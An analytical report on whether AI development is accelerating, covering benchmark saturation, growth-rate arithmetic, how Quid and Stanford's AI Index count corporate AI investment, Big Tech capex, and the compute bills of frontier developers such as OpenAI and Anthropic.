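# Measuring the speed of AI development from employment and investment trends

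## What does it mean to say that AI development is speeding up?

Artificial intelligence (AI) development is the work of designing, training and testing computer systems that do tasks that otherwise take human intelligence, such as writing software or translating text. Investment in this work and the number of people doing it have grown very quickly since about 2013, and commentators often cite that growth as evidence that the technology's progress is speeding up. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, shows that corporate investment in AI rose about fortyfold between 2013 and 2025.

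A fortyfold rise in spending is not necessarily acceleration, and it does not show how much better AI systems have become. In ordinary speech, "AI is speeding up" can mean that companies spend more than last year, that they add a larger amount each year, that their spending grows at a rising rate, or that the systems improve faster than they used to.

### Inputs and output measures

An *input* is something used to develop AI, such as money, people, or computing power (*compute*). An *output measure* is a measure of what AI systems can do, such as the share of exam questions a model answers correctly. Inputs can be a poor guide to outputs. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of how much compute well-known AI results had used, lists 0.089 petaflop/s-days for the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of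 calculation at a million billion operations per second.) A neural translation system in the same analysis used 79 petaflop/s-days, nearly nine hundred times as much, but the transformer turned out to be the more important advance.

The idea of tracking inputs systematically is about a decade old. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) objected that people made claims about the pace of AI that were too imprecise to check, and he wanted a model with explicit causes. Its variables would include hardware and, because people design the algorithms, human effort. He mentioned measuring effort in "quality-adjusted research years", a unit he took from Muehlhauser and Sinick, or by funding, which researchers had already used as a proxy for effort in studies of clean energy. Researchers would then compare these series with the historical rate of progress and try to work out what caused what.

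Regular data collection followed soon after. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, conceived the AI Index because he thought people discussing the field were "flying blind", according to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. The first edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), separated "how much" metrics, such as conference attendance and venture capital, from "how good" metrics, such as how well computers understand images or prove theorems. OpenAI's compute analysis came from the same wish to measure the field. OpenAI considered algorithmic ideas and data hard to track, and chose compute because it could be quantified.

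This report focuses on inputs, even though people care about output, mainly because output measures become less useful over time. Researchers usually test AI systems on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark *saturates* when the best models score so close together, near the highest score anyone has achieved, that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that this usually takes one to three years. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and rated the saturation of 29 as high or very high. Its index compares the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models with the statistical uncertainty of that gap, and it rates a benchmark as highly saturated once the gap falls below about 0.6 standard errors.

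The figure of 29 deserves some caution. The researchers shrank the effective size of each test (10,000 questions count as 100), which widens the uncertainty and makes models look more alike. When they used the full test sizes, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band. There is little doubt that benchmarks become saturated, but the number that have done so depends on the threshold used.

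A raw benchmark score is a poor guide to acceleration, even long before it saturates. Scores can only range from 0% to 100%, and Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the relationship between a model's general capability and its score on a benchmark. The curve is flat near 0%, steep in the middle and flat again near 100%. Steady improvement in models will therefore look like acceleration while a benchmark is new and like a slowdown once it is old.

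Researchers have built two measures that last longer. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines scores from about forty benchmarks into a single number for each model. When the same models have taken several benchmarks, their scores show which benchmarks are harder, and a model gets a higher ECI for doing well on the harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method. An ECI value is meaningful only relative to other values, but a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

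*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the *time horizon*, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's chance of success as tasks get longer. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are in human working time, not how long a model can work unattended.

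Even these measures change as tasks and models are added or replaced. When METR (2026) changed its task suite, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before and left the rest. Epoch AI builds the ECI from benchmark comparisons that change as new models arrive, so an old model's score can shift even though nobody has retested it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and the evidence for recent acceleration comes from the top end of the scale. For most of the longer tasks, the human completion time is estimated rather than measured. Tom Cunningham of METR has noted that a systematic error in those estimates could distort how much acceleration the measure shows for 2025 (METR, 2026). Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, similarly concluded from the year's statistics that capabilities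 are advancing quickly, while the ability to measure them is improving more slowly.

An analyst can count dollars and employees in the same units in 2013 and in 2026, and unlike benchmark scores, these counts have no ceiling at 100%. But the definition of an "AI company" or an "AI job" can change from year to year, so the figures may not be comparable over time even when the units are the same.

### Growth and acceleration

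Take any yearly quantity X, such as dollars invested or people employed. Its *level* is its value in a given year, X(t). Its *growth rate* compares that level with the level a year earlier, most conveniently as the natural logarithm of their ratio:

g(t) = ln(X(t)/X(t−1))

*Acceleration* means that g is rising. If g stays the same from year to year, the quantity may be growing very fast, but it is not accelerating.

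Logarithmic growth rates are less familiar than percentages but easier to work with. They add up over time, so the average annual rate over five years is the total divided by five, even if data for some years in between are missing. A fall and the rise that reverses it are the same size, whereas in percentages it takes a 100% rise to undo a 50% fall. Dividing 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the annual rate g gives the doubling time in years.

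Here are two invented series:

| Year | Series A | g | Series B | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| 2 | 20 | 0.69 | 15 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.69 | 30 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.69 | 90 | 1.10 |

In this section, growth is accelerating if its doubling time is getting shorter. Suppose series A starts at 10 and adds 10, then 20, then 40 in successive years. Its line gets steeper on an ordinary chart, but its doubling time stays at one year, so it isn't accelerating in this sense. Series B is accelerating because it multiplies by 1.5, then by 2, then by 3, which shortens its doubling time from about 20 months to under 8. Series A could also be said to accelerate in the physicist's sense, since its yearly increase keeps getting bigger. That use of the word is legitimate, but it also applies to a savings account with a fixed interest rate, so it doesn't help us tell whether conditions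 have changed.

Charts with an ordinary linear scale make steady exponential growth look like a recent take-off. If a quantity doubles every year, all values from more than three years ago sit in the bottom eighth of the chart, so the take-off seems to have started about three years ago, whenever the chart is drawn.

A *logarithmic scale* fixes this. It gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 40 to 80. Constant growth becomes a straight line with slope g, acceleration becomes an upward bend, and slowing growth becomes a line that flattens while still climbing. OpenAI's compute series contains both a bend and a straight stretch. According to a later addendum, the compute behind notable AI results doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, a g of roughly 0.35, and every 3.4 months after that, a g of roughly 2.4. The change around 2012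 was a large acceleration. The trend fitted to the years after it shows extremely fast growth but no acceleration.

The ECI's scale is already roughly logarithmic. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. The speed of progress is therefore the number of points gained per year, with no need to take a ratio first, and a steeper line means faster progress.

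Showing acceleration requires more data than showing growth. Two yearly values give one growth rate, but measuring acceleration takes at least three values, and a single unusually high year in the middle of a series will appear as acceleration followed by a slowdown. A yearly series from 2013 to 2025 has thirteen values, which give twelve growth rates and eleven changes between consecutive rates.

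### What a series counts

A *flow* is an amount per period, such as the dollars invested during 2025. A *stock* is an amount that exists at a given date, such as the number of people on a company's payroll on 31 December. Hiring and chip purchases are flows that add to the stocks of staff and compute. The stock often matters more for the pace of research, because people hired and chips bought in earlier years continue to work. If a company buys the same number of chips two years in a row, its purchases don't grow, but it still ends the second year with more compute as long as it retires fewer chips than it buys.

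Investment statistics can be yearly amounts or running totals. Stanford HAI reports private investment in American AI companies as $285.9 billion for 2025 and as $757.3 billion for 2013 to 2025 combined. A running total cannot fall, so the worldwide total of corporate investment kept rising through 2022 and 2023 even though yearly investment fell in both years.

Whether growth appears to be accelerating can also depend on whether we measure a stock or a flow. Series A doubles every year, but its running total is 10, 30, 70, 150. The total's log growth rates are 1.10, 0.85 and 0.76, which looks like a marked slowdown. This slowdown comes entirely from starting the count at zero.

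*Nominal* values are in the dollars of the day, while *price-adjusted* values allow for changes in what a dollar buys. In logarithms, price-adjusted growth is nominal growth minus inflation. A few percent of inflation makes little difference to a series that doubles every year, but choosing which prices to use is a harder problem. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026), a version of the AI Index investment series in constant 2021 dollars, uses American consumer prices because nobody has a comprehensive price index for the things that AI investment buys. The adjusted series therefore shows what else the money could have bought, not how much AI development it paid for. Spending understates the growth in compute if the price of a calculation falls, and it overstates the growth in human effort if companies bid up the pay of the same few researchers.

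### From growing inputs to faster progress

The argument from money and people to the speed of AI development has four steps:

1. The inputs to AI development are growing.
2. Their growth is accelerating.
3. More input brings faster progress.
4. So AI development is accelerating.

People rarely write out the whole chain of reasoning. Max Roser's 2023 Our World in Data article, *Artificial intelligence has advanced despite having few resources dedicated to its development*, carefully sets out part of it. Roser observed that AI had advanced for decades with small budgets and few researchers, that both had since grown substantially, and that this was one reason to expect AI to keep developing rapidly. Because he argued for rapid progress rather than ever faster progress, he did not need the inputs to accelerate. The 2026 AI Index adds that premise when it describes corporate investment as "accelerating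 within recent years", but it does not draw the conclusion about capabilities.

There are decent reasons to believe that more input helps. Brundage noted that faster hardware both improves the system running on it and lets researchers try more experiments in the same time. OpenAI reported that more compute led predictably to better performance in many domains, but that massive compute sometimes only exposes the weaknesses of current algorithms.

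But "more input brings faster progress" is too vague to support the conclusion, because it doesn't specify how much faster. If each researcher adds a fixed number of ECI points per year, doubling the staff doubles the pace. Steadily growing inputs are then enough to make progress faster every year, and the premise about acceleration is unnecessary. If instead each *doubling* of input adds a fixed gain, say five points, Series A yields five points every year, so progress is steady even though the inputs rise more and more steeply on an ordinary chart. Series B yields about three points, then five, then eight, so progress speeds up, but only because the inputs accelerate. If each doubling adds less than the one before, even Series B might produce only steady progress.

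## How much is invested in AI companies, and how is it counted?

The fortyfold rise in corporate investment comes from a Stanford HAI series based on the database of Quid, a company that analyses text and business data. The deals in the series totalled $14.6 billion in 2013 and $581.7 billion in 2025. They include takeovers and purchases of existing shares as well as new funding, so the total is much larger than the amount AI companies received.

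### How Quid finds and adds up the deals

Quid keeps profiles of more than 8 million companies worldwide. Most of the data come from Capital IQ, a financial database, and Quid fills the gaps from Crunchbase, which also covers young start-ups. To find AI companies, Quid searches business descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", as Stanford HAI explains in an appendix to the 2026 report. The search therefore matches both a hospital-software firm with a machine-learning feature and a company that trains frontier models, and it does not measure how much of either firm's budget goes to AI.

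Stanford HAI's private investment figures include only AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013, although the appendix starts the period in 2015. This threshold excludes the smallest start-ups, which lowers the number of companies counted but hardly affects total investment. Even if 2,000 companies were excluded, they could have raised at most $3 billion in total, less than 1% of private investment in 2025.

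Quid sorts the deals into four types, and corporate investment is the sum of all four:

- *Private investment*: a company sells newly issued shares or debt to selected investors, such as venture capital funds.
- *Public offering*: a company sells shares or other securities to the general public to raise capital.
- *Minority stake*: a buyer acquires less than half of the existing ownership of a company.
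- *Merger or acquisition*: a buyer acquires more than half of the existing ownership.

A company gets the money when it issues new shares, but the previous owners get it when a buyer acquires existing ownership. The same data appear in Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), and "external corporate deals" is the more accurate name.

### The totals since 2013

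These are the yearly values in billions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Stanford HAI labels the separate deal types in its charts only from 2017. The last column is the total minus private investment and acquisitions.

| Year | Corporate investment (total) | Private investment | Mergers and acquisitions | Minority stakes and public offerings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | – | – | – |
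| 2014 | 19.0 | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 25.4 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 33.8 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 53.7 | 25.7 | 24.7 | 3.3 |
| 2018 | 79.6 | 43.1 | 21.9 | 14.6 |
| 2019 | 103.3 | 58.2 | 36.4 | 8.7 |
| 2020 | 221.9 | 73.8 | 39.8 | 108.3 |
| 2021 | 360.7 | 145.4 | 175.4 | 40.0 |
| 2022 | 253.3 | 113.0 | 121.4 | 18.9 |
| 2023 | 201.0 | 104.3 | 82.3 | 14.4 |
| 2024 | 253.0 | 151.5 | 92.2 | 9.4 |
| 2025 | 581.7 | 344.7 | 214.4 | 22.6 |

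Total investment in AI companies more than doubled in 2020, but little of the increase came from venture capital. Private investment rose by about $16 billion that year, while minority stakes and public offerings together rose by about $100 billion, then fell by two-thirds in 2021. Our World in Data warns that large single deals can cause spikes in some years, and the 2020 increase looks like one of those spikes.

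Acquisitions contributed more than any other type of investment to the 2021 peak. They totaled $175 billion that year, and their decline accounts for $93 billion of the $160 billion fall in total investment over the next two years. Private investment fell by only $41 billion.

Private investment was back above its 2021 level by 2024, but total investment was still 30% below its 2021 level that year and passed it only in 2025. In early 2025, someone could therefore have used accurate figures to argue either that AI investment had reached a record or that it had never recovered from its peak, depending on which column they quoted.

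Private investment is the better series for tracking an input to AI development, because the money goes to the companies. Private investment plus public offerings made up between 40% and 51% of the total in 2021 and between 59% and 63% in 2025. (The ranges reflect the unknown split in the last column.) The share of the total that AI companies could spend therefore varies, and changes in the total partly reflect the market for takeovers.

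### Where the money goes

Quid recorded 5,505 private investment events in 2025. Only 28 exceeded $1 billion, compared with 15 in 2024, while 4,464 were for less than $50 million each. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 equals 12% of the year's private investment worldwide.

Private investment in AI companies rose by 127.5% in 2025. The number of deals with a known size rose by 56%, and the average deal grew by 46%, to $66.5 million, so more deals contributed slightly more to the rise than bigger deals did. Even without OpenAI's entire round, private investment would have doubled. The growth was therefore broader than suggested by Stanford HAI's conclusion that a small number of deals account for most of the money.

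In 2024, by contrast, private investment grew mainly because individual investments were larger. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), the total rose by 44.5% that year and the average investment event grew from $31.6 million to $45.4 million, while the number of events with a known size barely changed.

American AI companies received $285.9 billion of investment in 2025, which was 83% of the world total. They also received about nine-tenths of the increase since 2024. China came second with $12.4 billion and the United Kingdom third with $5.9 billion. Companies in California alone received $218 billion, so the worldwide figure largely measures investment in one state. These figures show where companies are based, which may not be where they spend the money.

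The share going to companies that advance AI is harder to measure. Companies that match a search for "generative AI" (systems that produce text, images or other content) and its variants raised $170.9 billion in 2025, nearly half of private investment. Stanford HAI also divides private investment by field and puts $143.2 billion, or 42%, under AI infrastructure, models, research and governance. The previous edition of its report placed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in roughly the same category. The rest went to fields such as data management ($31.6 billion), internet-connected devices ($14.6 billion) and healthcare ($11.8 billion).

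Neither figure measures spending on model development. A generative AI company may only build a product on another company's model, and a drug-discovery company may do original machine-learning research. Still, by either figure, at least half of private AI investment went to companies outside the category that matters most for the speed of AI development. Some of that money reaches model developers when those companies pay for access to their systems, but it then counts as revenue rather than investment.

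### Money that funds no new work

Acquisitions are the largest item in the total that doesn't directly fund development. In May 2025, OpenAI acquired io, a hardware start-up founded by the designer Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. The payment in such a deal goes to the start-up's shareholders. An acquisition can still speed up development, for instance if the buyer gives the team more compute or the sellers invest their gains in new companies, but its price doesn't measure that effect.

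Acquisitions can also make the same dollars count twice. Suppose investors put $10 billion into an AI company, which then spends $2 billion of it to buy a start-up. The series records $12 billion of corporate investment, although only $10 billion came from outside.

Other deals have much the same effect as an acquisition, but without one company buying the other. In July 2025, Google hired key staff from Windsurf, which makes AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion in licence fees for some of its technology. This combination of licensing and hiring fits none of Quid's four deal types.

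When existing shareholders sell their shares, the company receives no money, but the sale is easy to mistake for funding. Epoch AI's database of AI companies distinguishes *primary* rounds, in which a company sells new shares, from *secondary* rounds, in which employees or other shareholders sell theirs. Quid's definition of private investment covers only newly issued securities, so it should exclude secondary sales. They could still count as minority stakes, which is one more reason to prefer the private series to the total.

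A funding round's valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth, and only the amount raised is money the company can spend. Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a *post-money valuation* of $183 billion, meaning the value of the company including the new capital. Investors therefore valued Anthropic at about $170 billion before the round.

Even in a primary round, the company may not receive all the money when the round is announced. When OpenAI announced its $40 billion round in March 2025, it received $10 billion at once, and the other $30 billion was due by the end of the year. Counting the full amount at announcement doesn't affect the yearly total if the investors pay on time, but it overstates the money received in the quarter of the announcement. Yearly totals would also be distorted if a round were announced in November and mostly paid the following year.

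The press often reports a funding round while the parties are still negotiating, so Epoch AI charts only rounds that have closed. But a round can close with payments outstanding, so the totals can still include money the companies haven't received.

Announced building plans are even further from money received. Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners launched in January 2025, plans to invest "between $100 billion and $500 billion" by 2029, a range so wide that the plan is a statement of ambition. OpenAI's $300 billion contract with the cloud company Oracle is firmer, but it covers five years beginning in 2027. Neither should be counted as 2025 investment, although both were reported that year.

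### Changing labels and revised figures

Because Quid relies on descriptions to identify AI companies, a company can start being counted as one after rewriting its website. For example, a payroll-software firm might raise $20 million in 2022, start calling its product "AI-powered", and then raise $30 million in 2025. Quid would count the $30 million as AI investment even if the product had hardly changed.

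The effect on the trend depends on whether Quid also revises the totals for earlier years. If it reruns the search over the whole period, the firm's $20 million is counted in 2022, and its contribution to AI investment grows by 50%, to $30 million. If the old totals stay as they are, the firm's contribution jumps from zero to $30 million, which overstates the growth in investment by $20 million.

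Comparing two editions of the AI Index suggests that old totals mostly stay the same. Stanford HAI's 2025 and 2026 editions give identical figures for corporate investment in every year from 2013 to 2023, including $360.73 billion for 2021. Only the 2024 total changed, from $252.33 billion to $253.02 billion, because Quid found a dozen more private investment events.

The small revisions are a little suspicious here, though they would normally make a series look reliable. Quid keeps adding companies to its database, and Our World in Data notes that this sometimes raises the reported investment for particular years. If Quid had run a new search on a larger database, with a year's worth of rewritten company websites, at least one of those eleven totals would probably have changed. Another hint is that the series still has values for 2013 and 2014, which match the earlier edition, although the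 appendix describes a search for deals from January 2015 onwards.

The older figures most likely carry over from one edition to the next. This does not prove a bias, and Quid may have found no older deals to add. But if they do carry over, relabelling could inflate the growth of the series, and comparing these two editions would not reveal it. The comparison also cannot show how much the first estimates for 2021 changed, because both editions came out more than three years after that year ended.

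Relabelling probably affects the number of AI companies more than the number of dollars invested in them. The count of newly funded AI companies rose by 71% in 2025, to 3,499, and a small firm that has just started calling itself an AI company adds as much to that count as a laboratory with thousands of chips. It adds very little to the dollar total compared with the billion-dollar rounds raised by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are clearly AI companies.

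The company counts are also less consistent than the dollar totals. One chart in the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's report shows 1,073 newly funded American AI companies for 2024, while another shows 1,143, a difference of more than 6%.

Figures for subcategories change more between editions than totals do. The 2025 edition put private investment in generative AI at $33.9 billion for 2024. A rise from there to $170.9 billion would be about 400%, but Stanford HAI describes it in the 2026 edition as an increase of "over 200%". Either that wording understates the growth, or the 2024 figure was raised by at least $9 billion between editions. The private total for 2024 barely changed, so a revision that large would mean that companies already in the database had moved into the generative category. That would fit with how the search works, since more companies describe themselves as generative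 AI businesses every year. Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2025) cautions that the source does not fully disclose its methodology, so the explanation is hard to confirm from outside.

The list of fields has also changed. The 2025 edition had separate entries for semantic search and agricultural technology, while the 2026 edition has entries for AI agents and defence. If a field's figures are combined across editions, any apparent trend is likely to reflect changes in classification as well as in investment.

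Undisclosed amounts, by contrast, make the series understate investment, because a deal without a published price adds nothing to the dollar total. In 2023, 680 of 3,977 private investment events (17%) had no disclosed amount. By 2025, the figure was 324 of 5,505 (6%). If companies became more willing to publish what they raised, some of the recorded growth since 2023 comes from better disclosure. The effect on the dollar total is probably small, because billion-dollar rounds are hard to keep secret.

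### State money and other counts

Chinese state money is the biggest known omission from the geographical figures. *Government guidance funds* are investment funds that the Chinese state sets up to earn a return and promote its strategic priorities. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. For comparison, Quid's total for private investment in Chinese AI companies from 2013 to 2025 is $131.8 billion.

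Over that period, recorded private investment in American AI companies was 5.7 times the Chinese figure. Adding the whole $184 billion to China's side lowers the ratio to 2.4. The true ratio is likely in between, because the guidance-fund estimate begins thirteen years earlier and some of the money may already be in Quid's data. The appendix lists governments among the investors whose minority stakes Quid records.

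Guidance funds make less difference to the worldwide trend. Spread evenly over 24 years, $184 billion is less than $8 billion a year, which is small compared with worldwide private investment of $104 billion in 2023. But the money may not have been spread evenly, and a single total for 24 years can't show whether the funds' investment was speeding up or slowing down. In March 2025, China announced another state venture fund, worth $138 billion, for AI and other advanced technologies. If the money arrives, a data series that leaves out state funds will miss a larger share of Chinese investment than before.

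American public money is a smaller omission. Stanford HAI estimates that the federal government spent about $20.4 billion on AI-related contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Private investors put fourteen times as much into American AI companies in 2025.

Other counts of private investment use narrower definitions than Quid's. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* presents a series from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The series covers investment such as venture capital and excludes debt and grants. Quid's definition includes debt as well as shares, so the two series will diverge when AI companies borrow heavily, even if both are correct. Crunchbase's published totals are not a fully independent check on Quid's, because Quid takes some of its data from Crunchbase. If the two agree, it may be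 because they counted the same entries.

Epoch AI's database avoids relabelling almost entirely because its researchers choose the companies by hand. It covers developers of large general-purpose models that are near the frontier or commercially important, and takes its figures from company statements and press reports. Epoch AI rates each data point as "Confident" or "Likely" and warns that companies sometimes make false claims. The database has no formal criteria for including companies, and some obvious candidates, such as the Chinese company Alibaba, were missing for lack of data. It still measures money for frontier development more accurately than a search of 8 million company profiles, though it can't show how much the whole AI sector has raised.

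All these series omit what large listed companies spend on their own AI work. Quid's series excludes internal research, capital expenditure and publicly traded firms, among other things, according to Our World in Data. Anthropic has to raise money from outside investors, so its funding rounds are in the data. Google DeepMind develops competing models, but its parent company, Alphabet, funds its research internally, so there is no deal for Quid to record. If a team of researchers leaves Google for a venture-funded start-up, recorded AI investment rises even if they continue the same work.

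## How much do companies spend on AI research, chips and data centres?

Companies can raise money years before they spend it. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. Its operating costs for the first nine months of 2026 were $34.5 billion, including $18.8 billion for compute and infrastructure, and its $33.2 billion of revenue covered nearly all of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from similar funding and cash figures that the company "has spent very little money", which is true only of its investors' money. Anthropic's funding totals therefore include money it has yet to spend and exclude the research its customers pay for.

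Reported losses are also a poor guide to spending. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares, so they become more valuable as the company does. The operating loss was only $693 million.

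Money spent on chips or computing time has at least bought something that can train a model. Spending figures also include Google's AI work, which funding rounds leave out. But nobody publishes a single figure for AI spending. Large technology companies report their capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, without separating AI from the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, and until 2026 outsiders learned what they paid mainly from leaks.

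### The capex of four companies

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend more on AI data centres than anyone else. As listed companies, they report their capex every quarter and usually give investors a forecast, or *guidance*, for the year. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, citing a Financial Times count, that the four had spent about $410 billion in 2025. After their April 2026 results, Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* put their plans for 2026 at "as much as $725 billion".

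The "as much as" total adds up the top of each company's range. The April figures below come from 劉, in *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*, and the others from Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. All are forecasts for 2026 in billions of dollars.

| Company | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | about 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
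| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 695–725 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The total has barely changed since July. Since April, Amazon has added $20 billion to its planned spending and Alphabet $15 billion, while Microsoft has cut $20 billion. Microsoft's latest cut, of $5 billion, resulted from other firms delivering capacity late.

By the end of September the four companies had spent over $515 billion, including more than $210 billion in the third quarter. They would need to spend roughly $205–225 billion in the fourth quarter to meet their guidance, about as much as in the third, so the forecast looks realistic. According to Fitzgerald, third-quarter spending was 84% higher than in the same quarter of 2025 and, coincidentally, equal to 84% of their total for 2024. These percentages imply spending of about $250 billion in 2024 and about $114 billion in the third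 quarter of 2025, which fits the $410 billion total for 2025.

Stanford HAI's 2026 report puts Google's 2025 capex above $150 billion, which is almost certainly too high. After the third quarter, Alphabet forecast $91–93 billion for the year, according to Reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο*. A figure of $150 billion also wouldn't fit the four-company total, because Amazon and Meta together expected to spend about $196 billion, which would leave only $64 billion for Microsoft.

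Even correct figures for different companies may not cover the same things. The same Greek article reports a combined forecast of over $380 billion for 2025, but Microsoft's part covered a financial year that ended in June 2026. Estimates for Microsoft, including leases, ranged from about $94 billion to $140 billion. That $46 billion difference is larger than OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute bills for 2025.

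### What capex buys

Capex figures cover much more than AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and all four companies buy servers for ordinary computing work. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the spending goes to future capacity and to maintaining existing systems. Even within an AI data centre, chips are only part of the cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt site at $38 billion, and servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning one.

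Capex is hard to compare between years because some of the increase has come from higher component prices. Meta raised its 2026 forecast partly for this reason. According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory grew from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% by the spring of 2026.

But over a longer period, better chips have outweighed such increases. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the industry installed 2.7 times as much new compute in 2025 as in 2024, while capex at the large cloud companies grew by about 70%.

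### The compute bills of OpenAI and Anthropic

A frontier AI company's compute bill is closer to model development than a cloud company's capex is, because it excludes warehouses and other customers' servers. The known figures, in billions of dollars, are:

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | 0.43 |
| 2024 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| 2025 | 16.3 | 6.8 |
| First half of 2026 | – | 8.95 |
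| Third quarter of 2026 | – | 9.9 |
| 2026, planned | 50 | – |

These figures vary in reliability. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes the 2024 and 2025 figures from press reports on the companies' cloud spending. OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 is planned spending, according to testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's 2026 figures are the most reliable because the company published them in the prospectus for its public offering. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* puts the figure for the latest quarter at $9.9 billion, up 382% on a year earlier.

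The prospectus suggests that the leaked total of $6.8 billion for 2025 was probably about right. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute in the first half of that year, and the 382% increase implies that it spent about $2.0 billion in the third quarter. The leaked total would leave roughly $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter, which is a plausible, modest increase.

Epoch AI compared two independent estimates of OpenAI's computing capacity, both measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The first started from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Based on the power that Nvidia's chips draw, Epoch AI calculated that this would run the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. For the second, it used OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion to estimate how fast the company was spending by the end of the year, then divided that rate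 by the rental price of a chip to get 1.64 million. The margins of error are wide, but a badly wrong spending figure would probably have produced a larger gap.

OpenAI's leaked accounts are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, puts OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. However, OpenAI also rents compute from other firms and may pay Microsoft for other things.

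Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its data centres had about three-quarters as much power capacity at the end of the year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using chips that Amazon and Google design. The power figure may also be wrong, since it comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors.

The two companies also account differently for models that cloud companies sell on their behalf. Anthropic pays for the compute that runs its Claude models on Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI did not pay for the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Epoch AI thinks this choice could change its estimates of a developer's compute by 10–25%.

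Anthropic's most recent bill probably overstates how much extra compute it got. In the third quarter of 2026, the company bought $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than in its multi-year contracts. It had bought much of its other capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a quarterly bill combines these earlier decisions with urgent purchases at current prices.

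Compute commitments differ from annual spending because they cover payments due over many years. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and half of the total, $447.5 billion, falls due before the end of 2030. Treating the full figure as current spending would overstate the coming year's payments about thirteenfold.

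### How much of the compute develops new models?

Most of the world's AI compute probably belongs to, or works for, someone other than a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five largest developers used at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
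| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates for the five developers add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of around 20 million by then, but data centres need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the share rises to 51%. Epoch AI concludes that the five "probably" used less than half, and this caution is justified because the share depends on the installation time.

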